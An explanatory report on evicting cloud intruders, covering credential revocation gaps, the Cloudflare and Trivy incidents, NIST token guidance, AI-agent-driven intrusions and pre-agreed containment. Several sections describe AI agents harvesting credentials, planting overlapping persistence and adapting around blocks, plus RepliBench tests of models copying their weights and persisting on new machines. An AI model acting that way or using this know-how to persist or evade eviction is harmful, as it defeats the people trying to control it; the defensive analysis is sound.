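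The order of a rebuild depends on which parts can change the others. Responders secure the cloud account and the build pipeline first, since an intruder who controls either one could compromise the new cluster as soon as it exists. They then create the cluster and set its permissions and admission controls from reviewed files. After fixing the flaw that let the intruder in, they rebuild the images and start the workloads on new nodes. They keep the old cluster cut off from the network until investigators have finished with it.

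The new cluster needs new credentials, and they should go nowhere else. If the ticket company reuses the old database password for its rebuilt site, the intruder's copy will still work.

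## When does changing credentials end an intruder's access?

When the ticket company changes its database password, the intruder can no longer log in with the old one. But if the intruder is already logged in, it may stay connected, because many databases check the password only when a connection opens. Staff also have to close existing connections.

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one. Revocation makes the old one stop working early, and expiry ends it at a time set in advance. People often say they "rotated" a key when they mean that they created a new one and cancelled the old one, but a company can create a new key without cancelling the old one, and may do so on purpose in routine maintenance. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from NIST, recommends a period in which systems accept both keys, so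 that applications keep working during the change. During an eviction, this overlap gives an intruder who has the old key more time to use it.

### A session that outlasts its key

A program can use a long-lived cloud key to open a session, and the session token it receives works without the key. On AWS, a session opened through a role (a set of permissions that an identity can borrow) can last up to 12 hours.

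Suppose the ticket company's intruder uses the leaked key to open a 12-hour session at 11:55, and the engineer disables the key at noon. AWS now refuses the key but still accepts the session token, which has its own expiry time, so the intruder has access until 23:55, almost 12 hours after the engineer thought she had ended it.

She can end it sooner by revoking the role's sessions, which makes AWS refuse requests from every session opened before a chosen time. The company's own programs that use the role will also lose access until they open new sessions.

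| What the engineer does | When the intruder's session ends |
|---|---|
| Disables the key at 12:00 and leaves sessions alone | 23:55 |
| Disables the key at 12:00, then cuts off sessions at 12:05 | 12:05 |
| Cuts off sessions at 11:50, then disables the key at 12:00 | 23:55 |
| Disables the key at 12:00, having limited all sessions to one hour | 12:55 |

Cutting off sessions before disabling the key doesn't end the intruder's access, because the intruder can still use the key to open a new session. The engineer has to close every way of opening new sessions before cutting off the existing ones.

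Waiting for a session to expire ends an intruder's access only if the intruder cannot renew it. Many login services issue an access token, which typically lasts about an hour, and a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login. An intruder with a stolen refresh token may be able to keep renewing access for weeks.

The intruder can also use a session to create access that outlasts the session. If the intruder makes a second key at 11:58, none of the responses in the table will disable that key.

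CISA's red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to test their defences, could still reach cloud systems at two organisations after losing access elsewhere. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* reports that neither had mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens, although one isolated three compromised workstations in 10, two and 20 minutes. In one case, according to Wes (2026) in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, the team had used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application. That credential survived because the defenders had focused on the user's account.

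### What ends each kind of credential

| Credential | What ends it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Changing it | Sessions and connections already open |
| Long-lived cloud key | Disabling or deleting it | Sessions opened with it |
| Cloud session token | Expiry, or a rule that refuses older sessions | Keys and identities created during the session |
| Kubernetes token tied to a pod | Expiry, or deleting the pod or its service account | Access to outside services that check only the token's signature and expiry |
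| Kubernetes token with no expiry date | Deleting the secret that holds it, or the service account | Workloads created with it |
| Kubernetes client certificate | Expiry, or replacing the authority that issued it | Tokens created with it |
| Third-party app token | Revoking it at the service that issued it | Other credentials found in data the app could read |
| Signing key | Removing it from every system that trusts it | Sessions opened with forged tokens |

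How quickly revocation works depends on how a system checks credentials. Some systems look up each credential in a central record whenever someone uses it, so deleting the record ends access almost at once. Others accept any unexpired token with a valid signature. This is faster because it avoids a lookup, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

The Kubernetes API server confirms that a token's pod still exists, so it rejects the token soon after someone deletes the pod. But according to Kubernetes' documentation, an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry will accept the token until it expires.

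Client certificates are harder to cancel, because Kubernetes has no way to revoke one individually. Administrators can usually remove the permissions of the user named in the certificate instead. This fails for members of a built-in administrator group, because the API server does not check their permissions. If an intruder has a certificate for that group, the company must either wait for it to expire or replace the authority that issued it, which means issuing new certificates to everyone else.

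Ordinary staff logins can be difficult to cut off because several systems may each keep a session. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can disable an account and revoke its refresh tokens, but an application may have its own session with the user, which Microsoft's login service does not control. Wes suggests asking the owner of each critical application whether disabling an identity also ends the application's sessions. If the owner doesn't know, the company cannot assume that those sessions end.

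Companies also give outside programs tokens for reading their data, and changing an employee's password often leaves those tokens valid. In 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from a chat program to copy customer-support records that many companies kept in Salesforce. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched the stolen records for credentials and found 104 tokens for its own service. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use, and urged customers to replace any other password or token they had ever sent to its support staff.

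### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had already learned how much damage an incomplete rotation can do. In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained a large set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because staff mistakenly believed that nobody used them. That belief was a good reason to revoke these four immediately, since revoking an unused credential breaks nothing.

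An intruder began testing the stolen credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after the Okta breach. The intruder tried and failed to log in to Okta and to Cloudflare's dashboard. The next day, the intruder used the missed token and one of the missed service accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and read there about password resets, the rotation of secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

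On 16 November the intruder created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare removed the service account. Six days later the intruder installed command-and-control software on the server that ran the wiki and bug database.

Cloudflare's staff noticed the intruder on 23 November, when the intruder added the service account to an administrator group and set off an automatic alert. They deactivated the service account at 16:35, 35 minutes after the alert, and the fake employee account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, more than 17 hours later. The command-and-control software had given the intruder a way in that needed neither account, and staff did not remove the software until 11:59.

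Cloudflare then put much of its technical staff on a project called Code Red, which ran from 27 November to 5 January. They replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. They also reinstalled and restarted every machine in the company's global network. The intruder had tried and failed to enter a data centre in São Paulo that had not yet opened. Cloudflare sent that data centre's equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, and replaced it anyway.

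CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so the intruder had reached only a small part of what Cloudflare replaced. Cloudflare had reason to be cautious, because the intruder had gathered 76 code repositories on the compromised server, some containing encrypted secrets. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the intruder had copied the repositories elsewhere, but assumed so. Still, revoking four more credentials in October would probably have spared the company a month of work.

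### The Trivy compromise

An incomplete rotation in March 2026 did more harm to outsiders. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many companies run it automatically in their build pipelines, where it can often access credentials for their cloud accounts and code.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and stole a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident and replaced credentials on 1 March. On 19 March, the attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed a component that companies use to run Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to code that stole credentials. The code then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results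 they expected.

Aqua Security confirms that the rotation on 1 March was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) adds that the attackers could have used an old token to read the new secrets as the team created them, because the rotation took a few days and the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. The advisory does not establish that they did.

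A complete list of credentials would have kept Trivy's team from missing one, but the attackers could still have used an old token to steal replacements. To prevent that, the team also had to revoke the old token before creating any secret that token could be used to read.

The next attempt at containment was also incomplete. Aqua Security says the team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but the malicious GitHub component remained available until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, and these stayed available for about ten hours. According to GitHub, the attackers used separately compromised Docker Hub credentials to publish them. The attackers also made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. By 24 March, Aqua was revoking and replacing credentials across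 all its environments and moving away from long-lived tokens.

Any company that had run a malicious version had to assume the attackers held every secret its pipeline could reach. Trivy's incomplete rotation therefore forced many other organisations to rotate their own secrets.

### The order of work

Responders start by closing the path through which secrets leak, as Hugging Face had to do with its dataset processing.

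They then do the revocation from a clean machine, such as a laptop with a newly installed operating system, where the intruder cannot capture the new passwords. They use an administrator account that the intruder has never been able to use.

Staff can't replace 5,000 credentials at once, but they can choose an order in which no old credential that still works can read a new one. At the ticket company, the intruder's pod can read the cluster's secrets. If staff put the new database password in the cluster while the pod's token still works, the intruder can read it. They should remove the workload and its token before changing the password.

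Responders begin with credentials that can create or read others, such as administrators' keys and credentials for the company's secrets store. They can prepare the replacements somewhere the intruder has not reached. Then they revoke the old credentials, cut off sessions and connections, and deliver the replacements. Programs will have no working credentials between revocation and delivery, so parts of the site may stop for a few minutes or longer. The company can avoid the interruption by leaving the old credentials active during the handover, but then the intruder can use them too.

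The last step is to look for use of the old credentials. A failed attempt may come from the intruder or from one of the company's own programs that staff forgot to update. A successful attempt means that the revocation has not worked everywhere. Wes recommends comparing the time of the revocation with the time of the last successful request. If the engineer revokes a token at noon and an application still accepts it at 12:40, the intruder could have used it for at least 40 minutes after the control plane reported it as revoked. Staff then have to check what the intruder did in that time, including whether it created another credential.

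### NIST's guidance on tokens and signing keys

A stolen signing key undermines most of these steps because the intruder can keep forging new tokens with valid signatures. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with.

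On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidance on protecting tokens. NIST developed it with CISA for federal agencies and cloud providers, but says commercial companies can use it too. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, cites, as a warning, an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

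In their December 2025 draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain how an organisation withdraws a signing key. The organisation usually publishes a list of keys that applications should trust, so it removes the key from that list and then destroys every copy of the key, including backups. But Wes points out that an application may keep using an older list it has saved, so responders also need to make applications fetch the new list or confirm that they have.

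The draft also recommends limits on how long an organisation uses a signing key before replacing it:

| Where the organisation uses the key | Longest recommended use |
|---|---|
| A cloud service that signs tokens for several customers with shared keys | 30 days |
| A cloud service with separate keys for each customer | 3 months |
| An organisation's own system on its own premises | 1 year |

These limits cap the damage from an unnoticed theft. If an intruder steals a shared key on its first day of use, routine replacement should make it useless within about 30 days, provided applications stop trusting it. With a key held on an organisation's own premises, the intruder could have a year. That is far too long to wait once responders suspect a theft, so they need to withdraw the key early and accept that legitimate tokens signed with it will stop working too.

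Limiting where a key works also reduces the damage from a stolen key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say government systems should reject tokens signed with a provider's commercial key, and that a key made for one group of customers must not work for another. Such a rule would have blocked the forged tokens in the email theft, even though the intruders had the key.

Pogorelec reports that the final guidance makes cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers configure the services and review permissions. If an intruder stole the cloud provider's signing key, the ticket company would have to rely on the provider to replace it.

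The guidance also leaves out much of the ticket company's problem because it mainly covers tokens signed with asymmetric cryptography, in which a private key signs the token and a matching public key checks the signature. Kubernetes service-account tokens usually work this way, but database passwords and many long-lived cloud keys don't. The guidance may also need additions for AI agents. When the draft came out, the consultancy KPMG noted that further guidance on agents was to follow.

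### Replacing everything or letting credentials expire

A company that replaces all its credentials at once risks breaking its own services. NHIMG, an industry site about the identities that programs use, warns that a rushed change of signing key can cause services to reject legitimate traffic, and that the resulting outage can hide the original compromise. But if the company delays, a thief who has the old key can keep making tokens that services trust long after staff have detected the theft.

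Suppose a company has to replace 5,000 credentials, and each replacement has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something. The company should expect about five failures, and the chance of no failures is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. At 15 minutes each, replacing the credentials by hand takes 1,250 hours, or about 31 work weeks for one person. Automation can greatly shorten that time, but only if staff have set it up and tested it beforehand.

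Staff can see an outage and usually fix it within hours, but a missed credential may go unnoticed for weeks, as the four at Cloudflare did. It is therefore better to replace too many credentials than too few when logs are incomplete or the intruder had access to a store of secrets. If good logs show that the intruder could read only a few credentials, the ticket company can reasonably replace those first and leave the rest until after a busy day of sales.

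Short-lived credentials avoid part of this choice because they expire even if nobody finds the copies. If the ticket company's developer had published a one-hour token instead of a permanent key, it would have been useless to anyone who found it after that hour. Cybersecurity Dive reports that credentials set never to expire were among the six main shortcomings CISA identified through the red-team exercise.

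Expiry does not lock out an intruder who still controls whatever receives the replacement credentials. An intruder's pod gets a new token each time Kubernetes renews the old one, so the company still has to delete the workload. Short lifetimes also make every program depend on the service that issues the tokens. If tokens last an hour and that service is down for two hours, the programs that use them will stop. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft allows for this kind of trade-off by setting a standard token lifetime that organisations can vary according to how well they can revoke tokens and detect a compromise.

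Regular rotation also makes an emergency less disruptive. A company that automatically replaces its database passwords every month finds out which programs fail when a password changes, and can fix them before an emergency. It also has an up-to-date list of where each password is used. Cloudflare's staff lacked such a list when they decided that four working credentials were unused.

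## How do an agent's speed and adaptation change the response?

One person would need about 31 weeks to replace 5,000 credentials by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder's AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Mandiant traced the theft to a suspected criminal who was after money. The intruder broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then set up the agents with an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents searched for credentials, collected them and fixed their own technical problems without an operator.

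The six hours cover the harvesting but not the break-in that made it possible. Most published figures for agents' speed need a similar explanation, because their start and end points differ.

### What each clock measures

The smallest figure comes from Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, which analyzes the AWS logs from an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, one of the agentic offensive frameworks in CISA's November alert. An API call is a request from one program to another, in this case to Amazon's cloud. The calls averaged one every 2.5 milliseconds. A language model usually takes longer than that to produce a single word, so ordinary software must have sent the calls, probably after one decision by the model or a person. The figure shows only how fast a tool can act once triggered, so it can't be used to judge how much a person did.

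The same intrusion involved eight identities and four accounts over 16 days, and that scope matters more to a responder than the speed of the burst. Nobody could have interrupted the burst, but the victim had days to notice the intrusion. A team scoping the intrusion would have to search all 16 days of logs for all eight identities.

Amazon has a better measurement of an agent's own pace. One of the decoy systems it runs worldwide posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that an agent read the descriptions of the server's tools and took 348 milliseconds to pick the one that offered cloud credentials. It tried the false credentials within ten seconds. The agent then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, with almost no human help. A skilled person with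 prepared commands might keep up for a few minutes, but probably not for hours.

One of the fastest known takeovers of a real cloud account happened on 28 November 2025. The attacker went from first access to full administrative control of an AWS account in eight minutes, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. The security company Sysdig, which observed the attack, found strong signs that the attacker was using language models to explore the account, write code and make decisions. These signs point to AI assistance but don't establish that an agent ran the attack. The attacker also moved through 19 identities, and responders would have had to check every one.

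People did more of the work in the longer cases. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a Chinese group, used the ARTEX framework against hundreds of organisations. In some cases the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after selecting it. People still chose the targets, set the objectives and oversaw the operation.

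Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and made the important decisions, while agents carried out the steps and revised their plans as results came in. The agents used more than 50 known techniques in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks.

Counting all 336 hours in two weeks, the agents would be about 34 times faster. If people would have worked ten eight-hour days in that period, the agents needed an eighth of the working time, and the rest of the speedup came from not stopping at night. A company with responders on duty only during office hours gives attackers that second advantage even if they don't use AI.

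The slowest of these cases, investigated by the security company Sygnia, took 72 hours. A lone attacker broke into an AWS environment to extort its owner. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* that Sygnia believes the attack would have taken weeks without AI.

| What the clock covers | Time | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to full control of a cloud account | 8 minutes | Ran the attack with AI assistance | TechNadu |
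| 94 actions against a decoy | 12.7 minutes | Almost nothing | Faisal |
| Choice of target to privileged cloud access | Under 3 hours, in some cases | Chose targets and oversaw the work | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Theft of thousands of credentials, after the break-in | Under 6 hours | Broke in and set up the agents | SiliconANGLE |
| A ransomware attack | Under 10 hours | Set goals and made the main decisions | Unit 42 |
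| An extortion attack | 72 hours | One person ran several AI-assisted tasks | Muncaster |

Security companies often use one label for all of these intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance against "machine-speed intrusions", and *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. A responder planning for such an intruder could have eight minutes or three days, depending on the intruder's goal and how much access the first credential gives.

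### Human intruders and human responders

Human attackers were already getting faster before agents arrived. The average time between a break-in and the theft of data fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, according to Unit 42 figures reported by CXO Insight ME. In one case in five, it was under an hour. Sygnia's 72-hour attacker was slow by that standard. Unit 42 also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and reached data theft in 25 minutes, roughly 100 times faster than the two-day average. However, a simulation is easier to carry out than a real attack.

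Breakout time, another common measure, is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's benchmark is 29 minutes, according to AI CERTs.

Some widely repeated figures have little to do with AI. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's finding that the median time for one criminal group to hand a victim over to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group had begun installing the second group's malware in advance. AlgeriaTech's *From Hours to Seconds* mistakes the 22 seconds for the time an intruder takes to move between machines, and uses it to argue for automatic containment. There are good arguments for automatic containment, but the handover time doesn't support it.

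SANS estimates that AI is about 47 times faster than human benchmarks at gaining privileges and moving between machines. SANS based the estimate on its analysis of research by MIT, Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, not on measurements of the agents at Hugging Face. Those agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code in one pod to having administrative access across several clusters.

Responders' times vary just as much. One organisation in CISA's red-team exercise isolated three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Cloudflare deactivated a compromised account 35 minutes after an alert, and OpenAI began stopping its agents' test runs about five and a half hours after an alert. If the alert had come at the start of the attack, a 35-minute response would have left more than nine hours to spare in the ransomware case, but would have been 27 minutes too late to keep the fastest attacker from gaining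 administrative access in eight minutes.

All three response times are measured from when somebody read an alert. By then, Cloudflare's intruder had been logging in for more than a week, and Hugging Face's monitoring software had failed to page anyone. Faster containment would not have helped during that time, because nobody knew about the intrusions.

### Several jobs at once

The attacker Sygnia described ran four kinds of AI-assisted tasks at the same time. Some searched for credentials, some created new keys, identities and backdoors, some copied databases, and some shut down parts of the victim's systems to show what the attacker could do.

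A person working alone usually has to explore, steal data and set up persistence one at a time. Responders who catch that person starting to explore may therefore have time to act before any data is stolen. When an agent does all three at once, the first sign of exploration may come after the first theft, so responders have to protect data and look for persistence from the start.

The ransomware attacker in Unit 42's case used agents to set up overlapping persistence in login keys, cloud identities, build pipelines, container settings and small programs that the cloud runs on demand. According to Unit 42, agents make it easier to maintain and test them in parallel. A human intruder with 20 footholds may forget some or not notice when one stops working. Responders facing an agent should assume that every foothold they have not removed still works.

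The attacker also used stolen cloud keys to run AI models on the victim's account, so the victim paid for part of the attack. For that reason, Unit 42 recommends that companies keep an inventory of every AI model, key and connection they use. Responders can also use this inventory as a list of what to shut off.

Frameworks let people work this way who could not do so on their own. According to the FBI, quoted in Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) links ARTEX to about 46% of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure the Centre had identified worldwide, CyberStrikeAI to 28% and PentAGI to 14%. ARTEX's developer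 stopped publishing its code on 8 October, but people had already copied the project more than 12,000 times.

Many attacks at once also slow the response to each one, because a victim that relies on outside help may have to wait for it. Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters in late November they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. In the removal-rate model, slower response would lower *m* while agents raise *b*.

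### When an agent meets a block

An agent can react to failure by trying something else. In one campaign that Unit 42 studied, an agent called Hermes failed in its first attempts, then looked up publicly known flaws and chose more valuable ones to target, according to IT Brew. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, both automatically and manually, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

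That is a poor success rate, but the attacker may not need a better one, because 100 failed attempts that would take a person weeks use only some computing time when an agent makes them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also says attackers can keep costs down by combining free frameworks with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

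Agents also make mistakes that a person would probably catch. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attacker in Sysdig's case tried to connect to AWS accounts whose numbers the AI had apparently made up. Such errors are useful mainly as clues for defenders, since the attacker still gained full control.

Some controls do stop agents. In Unit 42's ransomware case, agents tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the victim's cloud systems, but the code repository's protection rules blocked them. The attacker had already taken over other parts of the network, so the rules did not end the attack, but they protected the files from which the company could rebuild.

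Because an agent can adapt to a successful block, responders have reason to keep watching afterward, as OpenAI learned with its package store. Forbidding the creation of any new identity is more useful than blocking one outside address, because it covers a whole class of actions, no matter which program or person requests them.

Failed attempts also leave records. Unit 42 recommends looking for bursts of requests and for logins that rapidly alternate between failure and success. CISA tells organisations to watch for sudden high-volume activity and disabled security tools. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that autonomous agents used standard tools in several campaigns but left distinct traces. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers much of the current activity noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect, but expects detection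 to get harder as the technology improves.

### Tests of self-replication

Other researchers study whether an agent could copy itself, including its model, to new machines and keep running there. The best-known test is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2025. It divides replication into obtaining resources, copying model weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. AISI tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

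The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. The models could do many of the steps but had trouble setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% two years earlier. The tests used simulated tasks, which are easier than completing the whole process against real defenders. But the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those AISI tested, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence that current models would fail.

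An agent can be hard to evict without replicating in this sense. If its model runs at a provider, it can create a new key in the ticket company's account without copying any weights. In the intrusions above, the known footholds were keys, identities, backdoors and altered settings. An agent may therefore still have access even if responders find no trace of a copied model.

### Whether speed calls for a different method

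Government agencies mostly describe agents as a faster version of an old problem. CISA takes this view in its 30 November alert. Most of the alert's advice would have been sensible ten years ago: installing security updates promptly, limiting each account's permissions, dividing networks into separate parts, and storing logs where an intruder can't alter them. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* takes the same position. The agency says that none of the weaknesses are new and that the agents' tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", as Martin reports.

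The claim fits most of the cases so far, in which attackers used leaked keys, excessive permissions and exposed servers, all common before agents. But it describes attacks from one autumn and may not hold for later ones. Greig reports Amazon's finding that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. On 1 December, a week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC called a new test result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

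Even if an agent uses only old techniques, its speed could make the scope-first doctrine unworkable. If it creates new footholds every hour, responders' list of footholds can be out of date before they finish it. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that manual security operations cannot fight autonomous attackers. The company sells automated defences, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which has no such interest, also warns that organisations may soon have minutes to make decisions they once had time to discuss.

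Hugging Face's experience gives some support to each side. At a debrief for security leaders, someone asked whether its response had been the standard playbook, only faster, and SANS records that the answer was "mostly yes". But SANS also concludes that the response had to move faster than the analysis, and that when the attacker is automated, rebuilding sometimes has to come before a full investigation. Rebuilding that early means acting before the full extent of the compromise is known.

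Acting early is still dangerous if responders remove only what they have found so far, as the ticket company's engineer did. An agent with overlapping persistence would probably replace what it lost even sooner than her intruder did. The agent's speed is a reason to contain it earlier, but it doesn't make a partial eviction any more likely to work.

The two positions are compatible if responders contain the intrusion broadly before determining its full extent. Unit 42 recommends "synchronized containment", in which automated playbooks revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze build pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. Responders do not need a complete list of footholds to do this, since they can stop new identities from being created everywhere without knowing which existing ones are false. If the freeze holds, the intruder can no longer add footholds during the search, so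 searching twice before removing anything can be useful again.

The intruder will notice a freeze, so responders lose secrecy. Secrecy matters less here than it would against a patient spy, because an agent that adds footholds every hour leaves responders little time to use it. But the intruder can still use any access the freeze leaves in place, including to delete evidence, so the company has to start scoping as soon as the freeze takes effect.

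### Containment agreed in advance

A broad freeze also interrupts the company's own work. If the engineer has to find a manager, who then has to call the head of sales, they may need an hour to agree on an action that takes a few seconds. CISA tells organisations to choose authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested" containment actions during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) treats this as one of the main demands in CISA's alert. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations to decide beforehand who can isolate an account, an application, a network or a service.

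The ticket company could begin with a list of possible actions. Sygnia's recommendations, which Muncaster reproduces, include allowing cloud management only from trusted locations, turning off remote access until containment is complete, limiting outbound connections to approved destinations and restricting access to code repositories. Limiting cloud management to trusted locations partly solves a problem the company had with CISA's SolarWinds plan, because the company can't unplug its cloud control plane but can restrict who reaches it.

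The owner of each system then works out what each action would break. If the payment service relies on an outside bank, for example, an outbound block must leave that connection open. The owner and the security team write down what evidence justifies each action, how long it lasts and how to undo it. They also name who may trigger it on every shift, including nights and weekends.

Next they test it on the running site at a quiet hour. They may find that the freeze on new identities also stops Kubernetes from replacing failed pods, or that the only person who can lift it is on holiday. For credentials, SANS suggests asking how long a company would take to replace all of them and when it last did so "for real". CISA recommends rehearsing the whole plan, and the Canadian centre advises practising for incidents that unfold within hours instead of days.

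When an alert meets the agreed conditions, the engineer on duty triggers the action without asking permission and tells the system's owner immediately afterwards. She saves evidence during the action, or just before it if that takes only seconds. CISA wants teams to practise collecting memory, files and disk images, because a team that has never done it will either delay containment or lose the evidence. Within a fixed period, perhaps 30 minutes, a second person reviews the action and decides whether to extend, widen or lift it.

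Automatic containment follows the same agreement, except that software triggers the action. CISA's alert mentions only authorised users, while Unit 42 favours automated playbooks. A company does not have to choose one approach for everything. The ticket company might divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Who may trigger it | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one workload | Software | Some customers see errors for half an hour |
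| Block new identities and keys | Software or the engineer on duty | Staff cannot start some new programs |
| Suspend an administrator's account and sessions | Engineer on duty | One person cannot work |
| Freeze software releases | Engineer on duty | Repairs and updates wait |
| Limit cloud management to trusted locations | Engineer on duty | Some remote staff lose access |
| Take the whole site offline | A named manager, with a deputy | No sales |

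The final decision stays with a manager because its consequences reach far beyond the security team. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all defensive problems are political problems", while attackers' problems are technical. An attacker's agent can crash a server without asking anyone, but if a defender's agent does so, customers lose a service and somebody has to answer for it. This accountability limits how much freedom a company can give its own agents, however capable they are.

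Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Canada found unauthorised activity on its networks, apparently by hackers with AI-enabled tools, and warned that it might take some public web pages offline while it installed security patches, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). Doing so would cut people off from pages they needed, whether or not an intruder ever reached those pages.

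### When the alarm is wrong

AlgeriaTech argues that companies should automate their first response and accept some mistaken isolations, because these do less harm than letting an intruder spread. Whether that is true depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how much harm each mistake would do compared with an hour's delay.

Suppose the ticket company starts 24,000 workloads a year and one of them belongs to an intruder. An automatic rule isolates any workload that looks suspicious and has a 90% chance of catching the intruder's. Each healthy workload it isolates costs $3,000 in lost sales before an engineer restores it. If catching the intruder immediately instead of an hour later saves $200,000, the rule saves an average of $180,000 a year before subtracting these lost sales.

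| Healthy workloads isolated | Mistakes a year | Cost of mistakes | Harm from an hour's delay | Average harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | $720,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $540,000 loss |
| 0.1% | 24 | $72,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $108,000 gain |
| 1% | 240 | $720,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 gain |

Because intruders are so rare, a rule that is right about 99% of healthy workloads costs far more here than it saves. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% makes the rule worthwhile. As the last row shows, the rule also becomes worthwhile if an agent can do five times as much damage in an hour as a human intruder.

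The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that immediate isolation would prevent, and *C* the cost of isolating a healthy system. Isolation is worthwhile on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For one workload, with *C* at $3,000 and *L* at $200,000, the threshold is about 1.5%, so software should isolate it even if the alarm is probably false. Taking the whole site offline on a busy day might cost $150,000, which raises the threshold to about 43%, so it could be worth waiting a few minutes for a manager to decide. The company therefore lets software isolate a pod but not take the site offline.

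The calculation leaves out some harms that are hard to quantify. After a dozen false alarms, staff may ignore the rule or ask someone to switch it off. At a hospital, wrongly isolating a system could endanger patients, so its owners would need a much higher threshold or a backup that could take over immediately. A company can lower *C* by making isolation quick to undo, which may be easier than making the alarm more accurate.

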